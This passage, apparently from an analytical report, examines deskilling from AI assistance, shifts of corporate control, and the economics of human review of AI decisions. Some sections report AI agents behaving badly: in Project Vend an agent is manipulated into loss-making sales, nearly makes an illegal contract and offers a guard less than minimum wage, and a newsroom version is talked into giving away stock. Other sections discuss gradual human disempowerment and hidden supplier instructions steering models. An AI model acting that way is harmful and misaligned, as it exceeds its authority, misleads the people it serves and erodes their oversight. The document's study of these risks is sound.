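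Bainbridge's point about long-term knowledge applies to boards, but her point about operators lacking time to assess the current situation applies poorly. Plant operators used to arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for the process, which they cannot do in an emergency. A board can usually take a week to catch up on the facts, but it cannot gain years of missing experience in that time.

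The argument also depends on routine cases preparing people for rare ones. This is plausible in a plant, where the operator uses the same controls for both. It is less certain in strategy, since renewing 50 leases might teach a planner very little about whether to leave a market.

### Does overseeing AI agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise agents have fewer chances to look for evidence and weigh alternatives themselves, so they become less able to judge what the agents do and therefore rely on them more. Some steps in this argument are better supported than others.

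| Step in the argument | Evidence cited | How direct it is |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers rely on shortcuts | Research on developers supervising coding agents | Direct, for software |
| Overseers lose touch with the work | The same developers, plus older research on automated control | Partly direct |
| Their skills decline with long use | Endoscopists using AI, essay writers using language models, personal accounts | Mostly by analogy |
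| Their careless approvals train worse systems | None yet | Conjecture |

The conclusion depends mainly on the third step. To test it directly, researchers would have to follow for months people who oversee agents, then measure how well they do the underlying work alone. The endoscopists used a system that marks suspicious spots on a screen, and checking those spots is a different task from approving an agent's plan. The essay writers' brain recordings showed reduced connectivity, but this does not establish that they became worse at writing.

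Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is a good reason to expect that adapting to agents will be harder, but it doesn't show that people cannot learn to do it.

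### Learning with AI's help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment, the strongest design for showing cause and effect. They asked 52 software developers to complete short tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

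Developers who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to score better than those who had it write the code. But they chose their own approach, so the keener learners may simply have asked more questions. The experiment also covered only one session, and it tested how people acquire a skill, not whether experts lose one.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The share of patients in whom a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect growths. After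 its introduction, the AI was used on some dates and not others, so the researchers could compare procedures done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, similar test in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again.

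| Share of patients with a growth found | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures are for adenomas, and the Norwegian ones for growths of at least 5 mm, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

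In Poland, detection without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed, and the later patients may have differed in other ways. Poland had suspended its national screening programme, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists and carry out nearly twice as many of the procedures studied.

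The middle column also makes the result harder to interpret, because detection with AI was lower than detection before AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both later figures would fall without anyone losing skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that regular exposure to AI makes doctors worse when they work without it. Trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI would then exaggerate its benefit. In a later reply to critics, they described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for proper trials.

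The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss or gain once they no longer had the AI. This is reassuring but does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors carried out fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, and they may also have improved with time, which could hide a loss.

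Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, it would be more like a habit of waiting for the system's cue than a lost ability. A firm's staff would then keep the habit while the system was running, but the firm might recover fairly quickly if its AI supplier failed.

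A third group, Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline. An editorial on their work, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, treats the result as reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve for unrelated reasons over such a long period.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed the medical research up to August 2026 and concluded that the evidence of harm comes from single or weakly designed studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. This seems right. Although the Polish study is a good reason to look for deskilling, it is a poor basis for predicting how much to expect.

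### An accounting team that lost its know-how

The evidence closest to ordinary office work is a case study, which is weaker on cause and effect but shows how a loss of skill can develop inside a firm. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a company that had automated part of its accounting. An earlier paper on what appears to be the same case, by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), describes an IT services firm whose software handled the accounts for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The software seemed to work well, but when management decided to discontinue it, staff found they had lost skills they now needed, and their daily work suffered.

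Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that reliance on the software had made the staff and the organisation complacent. People paid less attention to what they were doing, to keeping up their competence and to checking the output. These lapses can make one another worse. An accountant who no longer checks how the software writes off a machine gradually forgets the rules for write-offs, and is then less able to check the software's work.

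Workers and managers may both fail to notice such a loss while the software is running. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that even afterwards, the firm's accounting manager considered automation highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. He may have been right about the overall benefit, since years of saved work could outweigh a difficult few months. The case covers one firm and one kind of software, so it can't show how common the problem is.

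### What knowledge workers report

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used AI at work, which collected 936 examples of how they used it. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Respondents also described a shift in their effort from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing tasks to supervising them.

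The survey records people's own impressions at a single point in time. Someone who thinks less about an email because the AI writes good emails has lost nothing important, and the survey cannot show whether that person would think less clearly about a harder question. Confidence might also result from how people work rather than cause it.

None of this research measures strategic judgement. The tasks it covers, such as finding a growth on a screen, learning a programming library and accounting for machinery, all have answers that someone can check soon afterwards. To test strategic judgement, researchers could have planners diagnose firms' problems and propose strategies without AI, then repeat the exercise after two years in which only some of the planners had used AI. They would still need a fair way to score the proposals.

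### Who learns the work next

An organisation can lose judgement even if no individual does. When experienced people retire or leave, they take with them tacit knowledge, which is know-how built up through practice that cannot be fully written down. Organisations normally replace it by having junior staff learn on easier work, but AI often takes over that work first.

Suppose the two-factory firm has two senior planners and four juniors. The juniors collect costs, write first drafts and compare last year's forecasts with actual sales. A junior needs about eight years to become a planner the directors would trust with a factory decision. When the AI system takes over the juniors' tasks, the firm stops hiring juniors and its existing ones move to other jobs, which saves their salaries at once. Nothing seems wrong for ten years, because the senior planners still know the business and correct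 the system's drafts. When they retire in year 10, the firm has no one to replace them, and a new trainee would not be ready until about year 18.

The firm could hire an experienced planner from a competitor, but only if the competitor has kept training people, and each firm has a reason to let others pay for that training. A newcomer would also lack local knowledge, such as which customers threaten to leave every year but always stay.

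Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, try to include this cost in the decision to automate a role. The authors work at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander. Their score for the risk of losing tacit knowledge runs from 0 to 1:

0.4(1 − κ) + 0.3R + 0.3C

Here κ is how fully the knowledge can be written down, R is how hard the loss would be to reverse, and C is how critical the knowledge is. The firm should keep a person in any role that scores 0.70 or more.

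The formula draws attention to a neglected loss, but the weights come from the bank's own experts, and the paper applies them to stylised roles without measuring what happens after automation. The test also gives a doubtful result in the paper's own example. A senior role with five years' experience, heavy use of expert judgement and serious consequences for mistakes scores only about 0.56, which passes this test for automation. The paper also assumes that the score rises by 0.03 a year as knowledge fades, which would take the role to 0.71 after five years. A review at that point might correctly find that the firm should have kept the person.

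Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also warn that automations can each be safe but together leave nobody able to do the whole job. They call this automation debt. Their protocol issues a warning when automated tasks make up at least 80% of the working time in a process, unless the law requires a human at some step. That exception seems too broad, because a person who only signs off a result may know no more about the process than anyone else.

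The loss of junior posts matters only if the work in them taught judgement. Copying figures between spreadsheets teaches little, and a junior who uses AI to analyse three factory decisions a year might learn more than one who spends the year formatting a single paper. The less experienced doctors in Norway found more growths with AI and were no worse when they went back to working without it. But they still examined every patient themselves, whereas a developer can have AI write the whole program. A junior planner probably learns most by making a judgement, defending it to someone senior and seeing how it turned out, whether or not AI helps with the figures.

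### Skills that firms can afford to lose

People have always given up skills when tools made them unnecessary. Penttinen, in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, considers this necessary for organisations to benefit from automation. The harm arises when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand and cannot respond if the system fails. The two-factory firm's planners can therefore forget how to lay out a board paper, but they must still be able to tell whether a sales forecast is realistic as long as the directors rely on them to check it.

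Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" in their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which has the same title as the Polish study. A doctor who uses AI to detect growths might give less attention to each frame and more to examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do next. They compare this to the use of calculators and autopilots, and argue that it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills they need if the AI is absent or wrong.

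An AI system that drafts strategy is more like an autopilot than a calculator, since it can fail on the unusual decisions for which the firm has no ready answer. Forgetting long division does little harm because a calculator almost never gets a sum wrong. But an autopilot returns control to the pilot in difficult conditions, and Budzyń and colleagues cite research in which heavy automation weakened pilots' manual skills.

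Planners may also gain skills, such as framing a problem well for an AI system or comparing many more options, but a firm should check that they have done so and not assume that they use the freed time to think better. Critics reply that most studies are short and that people may adapt over several years. They may, but a three-month study would also miss any loss of skill that comes when a generation retires, which weakens this objection.

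### Keeping skills in use

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if this was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. They also suggest giving reviewers who miss planted errors a break, a different task or retraining. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well people perform with and without it.

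There is little evidence that these measures work. Mitchell and colleagues do not test the combination they propose. The Polish study gives a reason to doubt the measures, because its doctors still performed 47% of procedures without AI after it was introduced. If the fall in detection was real deskilling, this frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

Those AI-free days were not designed as practice, though, and the doctors had no special feedback on what they had missed. Bainbridge held that people develop knowledge by using it and learning how well it worked, so unaided work may do more good if someone reviews it afterwards. This is a reasonable guess, and a trial could test it, for example by giving half of the doctors feedback on their unaided work.

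The two-factory firm could have a planner write one strategic options paper each quarter without AI, including the problem, the criteria and the time horizon. A senior colleague would then compare it with the system's version and discuss the differences. If the paper takes 40 hours instead of five, the practice adds 140 hours of work a year. Having a junior write it would also give them a chance to learn the work, and rotating the task would spread the knowledge among several people.

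Directors can use old decisions as a simple simulator. They could receive the papers for another company's past acquisition, with the company's name and the outcome removed, and decide what they would have done. Bainbridge warned that no simulator can reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so training has to develop general ways of solving problems. Past cases have the same limit, and directors may also draw too strong a lesson from one result that owed a lot to luck.

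The firm will find it hard to tell whether any of this is working. Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 procedures, and their estimate of the fall still ranged from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The firm can test its staff on hundreds of invoices or sales forecasts, but four unaided strategy papers a year are too few for statistical analysis. Senior planners will have to read the papers and judge whether the thinking is getting worse, which they can do only while they still have the skill.

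## Who gains control when staff lose it

The planners at the two-factory firm used to shape its strategy by choosing the figures and writing the options. If an AI system does this work, their influence may pass to the chief executive, the owners or the system's supplier. It may also pass to no one, if the firm's direction comes to depend on many small handovers that nobody considers together.

### The chief executive and the board

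Ferreira and Li predict that a chief executive's private use of AI leads to a less independent board. They derive this from a model with one chief executive, a board with a single director, and shareholders who decide how independent the board is. The chief executive works to find a deal and then has to judge whether it is worth doing. Nobody, including her, knows how able she is. If she cannot judge the deal herself, she can ask the board for help, which succeeds with probability 1 − η. It can fail because helping her distracts the board from its routine duties.

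Asking for help also reveals a weakness. A chief executive who has had to ask could judge only a third of future deals on average, while a newcomer could judge half. A tough board will therefore replace her, and she will lose the private benefit of the job, B. The shareholders choose her bonus for a successful deal, w, and the probability that the board will be tough, π, which measures its independence. She asks for help only if

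(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ B

The left side is what she can expect if she asks, and the right side is what she gets if she stays silent, in which case the deal fails but she keeps her job. To get her to ask, the shareholders may have to choose a friendlier board than they would otherwise like.

AI makes silence more attractive. If an AI system has probability κ of solving a problem that she can't, the right side becomes κw + B, and the shareholders must reduce π to keep her talking. Ferreira and Li call this the AI's role as a coworker. AI can also be a tool that multiplies her ability by α. She then succeeds more often, so a smaller bonus is enough to make her look for deals. But it also gives her less reason to risk asking for help, so the shareholders again need a friendlier board.

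The table uses their formulas with the values from their diagrams (η = 0.4, B = 0.048 and a cost of 0.02 for finding a deal). A successful deal is worth 1, and profit covers both periods of the model.

| AI available to the chief executive | Chance of a tough board (π) | Chance that the board replaces her | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 1.565 |
| Tool (α = 1.5) | 38% | 13% | 1.704 |
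| Coworker (κ = 0.2) | 28% | 14% | 1.563 |
| Both | 23% | 8% | 1.700 |

The coworker role nearly halves the chance that the board replaces her but reduces profit by only about 0.1%, while the tool raises profit by 9%. These figures are based on illustrative values, so they don't indicate how large the effects would be in real firms. Still, owners who look only at profit could miss a large loss of oversight.

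The chief executive is no better off in any of these cases, because lower pay exactly cancels the benefit of a safer job. She also keeps asking the board for help after the shareholders make it friendlier. AI affects the outcome just by being available, so directors could not detect the problem by counting how often she uses it.

If the board's own AI raised its success rate from 60% to 70%, the chance of a tough board in the coworker case would recover from 28% to about 35%, still well short of 50%. Ferreira and Li also consider AI that helps directors discover problems the chief executive has not mentioned. In their model, such AI makes no difference, because the shareholders have already given her enough reason to mention them.

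The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the firm can neither stop the chief executive from using AI nor see when she does, which is realistic if she has a phone. The second is that she can keep a deal from the board. She may be able to do this with a possible acquisition she decides not to pursue, but closing a factory would normally need the board's vote. The third is that shareholders can adjust the board's independence, which may be hard if they are numerous or if rules fix the board's composition.

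The assumption most likely to fail as AI improves is that the board gives better advice than the AI system (1 − η > κ). Once that stops being true, the chief executive has no reason to ask the board for advice, even if the board is friendlier. The directors would then lose the information they get from her requests for help.

Nobody has yet tested the model's predictions of less independent boards, lower pay and fewer dismissals. Ferreira and Li say a good test would need a change in chief executives' use of AI that was unrelated to the rest of the firm, because a company that adopts AI everywhere may change its board for other reasons.

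### Owners

Owners might instead use AI to take control back from managers. They delegate to managers largely because managers can respond to events that fixed rules don't cover. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that owners could have a machine continuously calculate the best decision in some areas, and could even leave general monitoring of the business to it. Managers' legal duties of loyalty and care would then matter less, because managers would make fewer decisions at their own discretion.

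Here the owners choose the system and its instructions, whereas in Ferreira and Li's model the chief executive uses her system in secret. Who gains control may therefore depend on who can configure the system and read its records. A family that owns a whole firm could do this fairly easily, but 50,000 small shareholders would first have to agree on the system's goals, and they might well leave that job to the chief executive.

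### What staff contributed besides labour

Staff bring local knowledge to a decision. A shift supervisor may know that a factory's best machinists would retire rather than move to another site. Staff also disagree with their superiors, as when a production manager warns the board that a cost estimate is wrong. They can also refuse to take part. For example, a personnel manager might decline to prepare dismissals until the firm has talked to the people affected.

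*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how staff can limit a government's power by refusing orders. Even a totalitarian state needs people to run its security forces, and those people can question or disobey orders. Firms face similar limits, but strikes become less of a threat if AI can do the strikers' work, and an industry that many people consider harmful could staff itself with AI.

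A decision is much more likely to meet resistance if it needs many people's cooperation. If closing a factory takes the work of 40 managers, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or objecting publicly, there is about a 55% chance that at least one will. If AI reduces the number of managers needed to five, the chance falls to about 10%. These figures assume that the managers act independently, but in practice one refusal may encourage or deter others.

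Refusal can also do harm. Managers may block a sensible closure to protect their own jobs, or hide figures that would support it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list corruption and independent power bases among the things a government could avoid by replacing officials with AI. If staff can no longer obstruct decisions, a firm will carry out both good and bad ones faster.

AI agents are unlikely to replace staff dissent unless told to. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request from a person or another agent, because it tends to please and to follow instructions. A firm can instruct an agent to look for objections, and it may find good ones, but whoever writes that instruction can delete it. The agent also cannot resign in protest or go to a newspaper. Where staff have a works council, its ability to object does not depend on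 the chief executive's instructions.

### Flatter firms and executives who ask AI

There is some evidence that firms that invest in AI have proportionally fewer managers. In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) used CVs and job advertisements to study American listed companies outside the technology sector. Van Reenen (2022), who discussed the paper at a conference, gives the sample as 1,218 firms. Babina and colleagues measured each firm's AI investment by the share of its employees with AI skills, and compared changes in that share from 2010 to 2018 with changes in the rest of the workforce.

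Where the share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more, the share of junior employees rose by 1.6 percentage points, while middle managers' share fell by 0.8 points and senior managers' by 0.7. (The paper gives these changes as percentages, but they add up to almost zero, as percentage-point changes in shares of one total must.) The share of workers without a college education fell by 7.2 points.

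Babina and colleagues suggest that AI makes knowledge easier to obtain, so employees at every level can solve more problems themselves and each manager can supervise more people. In *Artificial intelligence and firm-level labor and organizational dynamics*, a summary for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Ivanchev (2023) adds that this gives employees more autonomy. If so, some of the control that middle managers lose passes to junior staff.

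A smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer managers, because earlier work by the same researchers found that firms investing in AI also grew. If a firm grew from 1,000 to 1,100 employees while the share of middle managers fell from 15% to 14.2%, it would go from 150 middle managers to 156. The figures also cover who worked at these firms but not who made the decisions. They end in 2018, before firms had language models that could draft a strategy, and the growth in junior posts may not have continued.

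In a more recent survey of 200 British business leaders, reported in Confluent's *UK bosses can't make decisions without AI*, 46% relied more on AI than on their colleagues' advice, and 65% said decision-making had become less collaborative since they adopted it. About 70% second-guessed their own judgement when it conflicted with AI's recommendation, and 27% used AI to guide decisions such as hiring and firing. Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* concludes that AI seems to encourage leaders to behave as if they had no colleagues or did not need them.

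Confluent, which sells technology for moving data in real time, commissioned the survey, and a research agency carried it out in the second half of 2025. Confluent's press release also reports that 91% of leaders would feel more confident using AI with real-time data. ITPro's *Real-time data remains the voice that every leader must hear* presents the same survey as evidence of demand for data streaming engineers. Confluent had a reason to ask questions that would make AI seem indispensable and existing data inadequate, though that does not make the 46% false.

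The press release says that 62% use AI to make "the majority of their decisions", but the page for the full report, Confluent's *Quick Thinking 2.0*, says only that 62% use it "to make their decisions". It also says that 59% still frequently rely on gut instinct. Even if the 200 leaders were a random sample, the true figure for the 46% could be anywhere from about 39% to 53%. The "colleagues" could also be fellow executives, so the survey does not establish that junior staff have lost influence.

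### Suppliers

A supplier can influence a decision without knowing that anyone is making it. Park cites research showing that framing and defaults steer people's choices whatever the substance of the options. An AI system that selects the options and describes their trade-offs can affect a decision through both framing and defaults.

Suppose 1,000 manufacturers are in the same position as the two-factory firm, and all of them use one supplier's model and let it set the time horizon. On that firm's figures, converting the second factory is better over five years, and closing it is better over three. If an update shortens the model's default horizon from five years to three, the recommendation changes from converting to closing for every firm. If a tenth of the boards follow the recommendation without question, 100 factories will close that would otherwise have stayed open. None of the boards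 voted for a shorter horizon, and the supplier may only have wanted more cautious forecasts.

Suppliers can also change how a system behaves without changing the model, by adding instructions that the system receives before the user's request and the user normally does not see. An instruction to avoid long-range forecasts could shorten the horizon just as the update did. A supplier could also use hidden instructions to promote its own products. If a software company builds a board-paper program on another company's model, both companies can add instructions, and the planner may see neither set.

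A contract with the supplier gives the firm limited protection. Park cites the economic theory that no contract can cover every contingency, so much depends on who has the right to decide what it leaves open. A contract for an AI service can promise notice of updates, but it is unlikely to specify how the next version should weigh skilled jobs against cash. Unless the firm specifies this in its own instructions, it will be determined by the supplier's training.

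Models may share some behaviour that no supplier chose. Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, and later models learned from that text. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, and suppliers now usually adjust their public models to prevent it. A habit of recommending closures could spread in the same way and attract much less attention.

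*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, gives the example of people delegating more and more decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies, which gain influence as a result. The example illustrates a concern and does not measure how far this has happened. Suppliers with this influence still lack control if they don't know what their customers are deciding or how a change will affect them. A supplier that studied those effects and used them to get the results it wanted would have real authority over many firms at once.

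### When control passes to no one

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy and other institutions even if no person or machine set out to take it. People now influence firms openly, for example through boycotts and strikes. Firms also have to take account of people because they need workers and customers. If AI does the work, firms will need fewer workers and people without wages will have less to spend, so boycotts and strikes will lose much of their force.

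They expect competition to push firms in this direction. A company that insists on strict human oversight may be slower and more expensive than a rival that gives AI more authority. A firm can also copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas training a planner may take eight years. And if firms expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to train people for it, which leaves fewer capable people and makes automation seem more necessary.

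The two-factory firm could hand over its strategy to AI through a series of sensible decisions. It lets AI write the agenda because the chair is busy, then the summaries because the board packs are too long, then the options because the drafts are good. When a planner retires, the firm doesn't hire a replacement because the other planners have time to spare. Each change saves money and passes its review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues more generally that every handover to AI agents can look reasonable and stay well controlled while people's overall influence shrinks. It adds that market forces do little to prevent this, because much of the harm, such as the loss of dignity in work, is not economic.

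Competition can push firms to drop oversight that is worth keeping. For example, human review might cost a firm $1 million a year and prevent mistakes that would cost the firm $0.7 million and its staff another $0.5 million, such as through needless moves and dismissals. The review is worth more than it costs, but the firm saves $0.3 million by dropping it. A rival that drops its own review can lower its prices, and the first firm may then feel it has to do the same.

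But if the mistakes would have cost $1.5 million, competition would favour the firm that kept its reviewers. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore depends on AI becoming good enough that human review no longer pays for itself. They expect this to happen eventually, but their paper is theoretical and does not measure how close firms are to that point.

Reversing the process may be hard. A firm that wants its planners back has to find people who can still do the work, then pay salaries that its competitors don't. Governments could require every firm to do the same. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies that profit from AI will use their money to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. This would make reversal slower and more expensive, though not impossible.

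### Objections

Critics of the argument point out that people will still own the companies. Shareholders can dismiss a board, and a board can cancel its contract with an AI supplier. They could also use their own AI advisers to warn them when a system no longer serves their interests. This is a good reason to doubt that firms would escape human control entirely. But the right to replace a system is formal authority, and it is much less useful if the owners cannot tell that anything is wrong, or if every alternative makes similar recommendations. The owners' control also does little for employees who own no shares.

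Another objection is that delegation can increase control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that AI which truly shared their aims might handle difficult problems better and give people more effective control. A board that wants to protect skilled jobs might do so more reliably through a system that follows its wishes than through managers with their own plans. This depends on the system sharing the board's aims, which the board needs some independent knowledge to check.

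The same essay asks why people could not deal with the problems as they emerge. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a similar criticism from sociology. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the past, people have organised against new technologies, fought over them and changed how others used them. In a small example from Vuori's study, members of management boards shamed colleagues for using AI.

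Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but expect competition to displace the firms and people who resist. Whether it will is an open question. Jedlička also stresses that people act on what they believe, even when it is false. For example, customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. If executives believe that every competitor is handing decisions to AI, they may do the same, even if the belief was false at first. Accurate information about what other firms are doing could slow this handover.

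AI may also give staff more information than they had before, as Babina and colleagues' explanation of flatter firms implies. A machinist who can ask an AI system about the accounts no longer needs a manager to interpret them, and could write a serious proposal for avoiding closure. But the firm decides which documents the system can search. The directors also don't have to read her proposal, so better information gives staff more influence only if someone with authority has to respond to them.

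Kulveit and colleagues suggest checking whether people are losing control by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. The two-factory firm would probably report zero on both measures, since its board votes on every major decision. It would learn more by recording who chose the question, the options and the time horizon for each decision.

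## Decisions made without human approval

A firm can also deliberately let an AI system's decisions take effect without a person approving each one. This saves reviewers' time and removes the delay of waiting for their approval. It may also improve the decisions, because some reviewers make them worse on balance.

### Experiments on people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI systems, and combinations of the two performed a task. On average, the combination did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

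The table shows the difference between the combination and the better of the two, measured in standard deviations (Hedges' g). A minus sign means the combination did worse.

| Experiments in which | Gap |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| The task was to choose among set options | −0.27 |
| The task was to create something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |
| AI alone did better than people alone | −0.54 |
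| People alone did better than AI alone | +0.46 |

The gain on creative tasks was not statistically significant on its own, but it differed significantly from the loss on choices. The last two rows show the largest contrast. In one set of experiments, AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone with 55%, and people using the AI with 69%. In identifying birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

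In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as an approver does. The results therefore support removing the approver where the firm knows that AI is clearly better at the task. A firm that can't measure how well people and AI each perform can combine them to avoid relying on the worse one alone. With the hotel reviews, a firm that wrongly trusted people alone would have scored 55%, instead of the 69% that people and AI scored together.

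The pooled experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few of them tested the kind of language model now used to draft strategy papers. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI. As of October 2026, the gap was −0.35 across 54 experiments, or −0.20 without eight outliers, so the pattern is not confined to older systems. However, AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, with only small checks by people. The analysis also accepts only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the models it covers are probably out of date too.

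In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This comparison was exploratory, and only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance. But the result suggests that a firm might gain more by giving staff the parts they do best than by having them approve everything the AI does.

### When review adds errors

Suppose an AI system at the two-factory firm settles 1,000 warranty claims a month and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer then checks every claim. She corrects 40% of the wrong decisions, which is 20, and overturns 3% of the 950 right ones, which is 28.5. The firm now makes 58.5 errors instead of 50.

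The 40% is close to the share of errors that managers caught in the "AI employee" experiment, while the 3% is an assumption. This reviewer is 13 times more likely to overturn a wrong decision than a right one, but the right ones are so numerous that she still adds more errors than she removes. If c is her catch rate and f her false rejection rate, she reduces the number of errors only when the system's error rate is above

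f / (c + f)

With her figures, that is 0.03/0.43, or about 7%. As the system improves, a reviewer has to be more accurate to be worth having.

Errors also differ in cost. Review still saves money, before the firm counts her time, if the errors she corrects cost over about 1.4 times as much as those she adds (28.5/20). This could easily be true if she mostly catches large invalid claims and mostly errs by refusing small valid ones. If each error she corrects would have cost $500 and each one she adds costs $100, she saves the firm $7,150 a month, or $7.15 a claim. At $60 an hour, that covers about seven minutes of checking per claim.

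### Giving AI the last word

A firm that keeps its human reviewer can still choose whether the reviewer or a machine makes the final decision. *Optimal Integration* (Zhong, 2025) models decisions that pass through several layers of people and technology, each of which can correct errors but may also add new ones. In the model, a layer's quality is its ability to correct errors relative to the new errors it adds, and the highest-quality layers go last. Avoiding new errors matters most in the last layer, because nobody will correct them afterwards.

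A small calculation gives the same rule. Suppose the firm has an AI checker that corrects only 30% of wrong decisions but overturns just 1% of right ones. The rate at which it corrects wrong decisions is 30 times the rate at which it overturns right ones, compared with about 13 times for the reviewer.

| Who checks the 1,000 claims | Errors left |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 |
| Reviewer alone | 58.5 |
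| AI checker, then reviewer | 55.4 |
| Reviewer, then AI checker | 50.4 |
| AI checker alone | 44.5 |

If the firm uses both the reviewer and the AI checker, the AI checker should go last, even though it catches a smaller share of the errors. Here the firm would do better still with the AI checker alone, but that depends on how good the original decisions are. If 200 of the 1,000 were wrong, the reviewer followed by the AI checker would leave 109 errors, compared with 148 for the AI checker alone.

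According to Ferreira and Li, Zhong's model implies that AI is typically best as the final decision-maker. That conclusion requires AI to add few new errors, which is more plausible for software that compares a claim with a contract than for a language model that may invent a fact. The calculation above also assumes that the two layers miss different errors. An AI checker built on the same model as the system that settles the claims may miss many of that system's mistakes.

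### Three businesses run by AI agents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, have tried letting agents run small businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office where an agent called Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius".

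In a second phase, Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools for tracking costs. It also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. By December 2025, there were also machines in New York and London.

Anthropic had also added a second agent as chief executive, which took over part of an approver's job. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic suspects the business may have started making money despite the second agent.

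In the trial, people delivered the goods, filled the shelves and dealt with difficult situations, and Claudius needed a person's approval before buying anything. Staff pointed out that an onion contract it was ready to make would be illegal, and that it had no authority to hire a security guard, whom it had offered less than the minimum wage. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that a version in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom went bankrupt after reporters manipulated it into giving away its stock.

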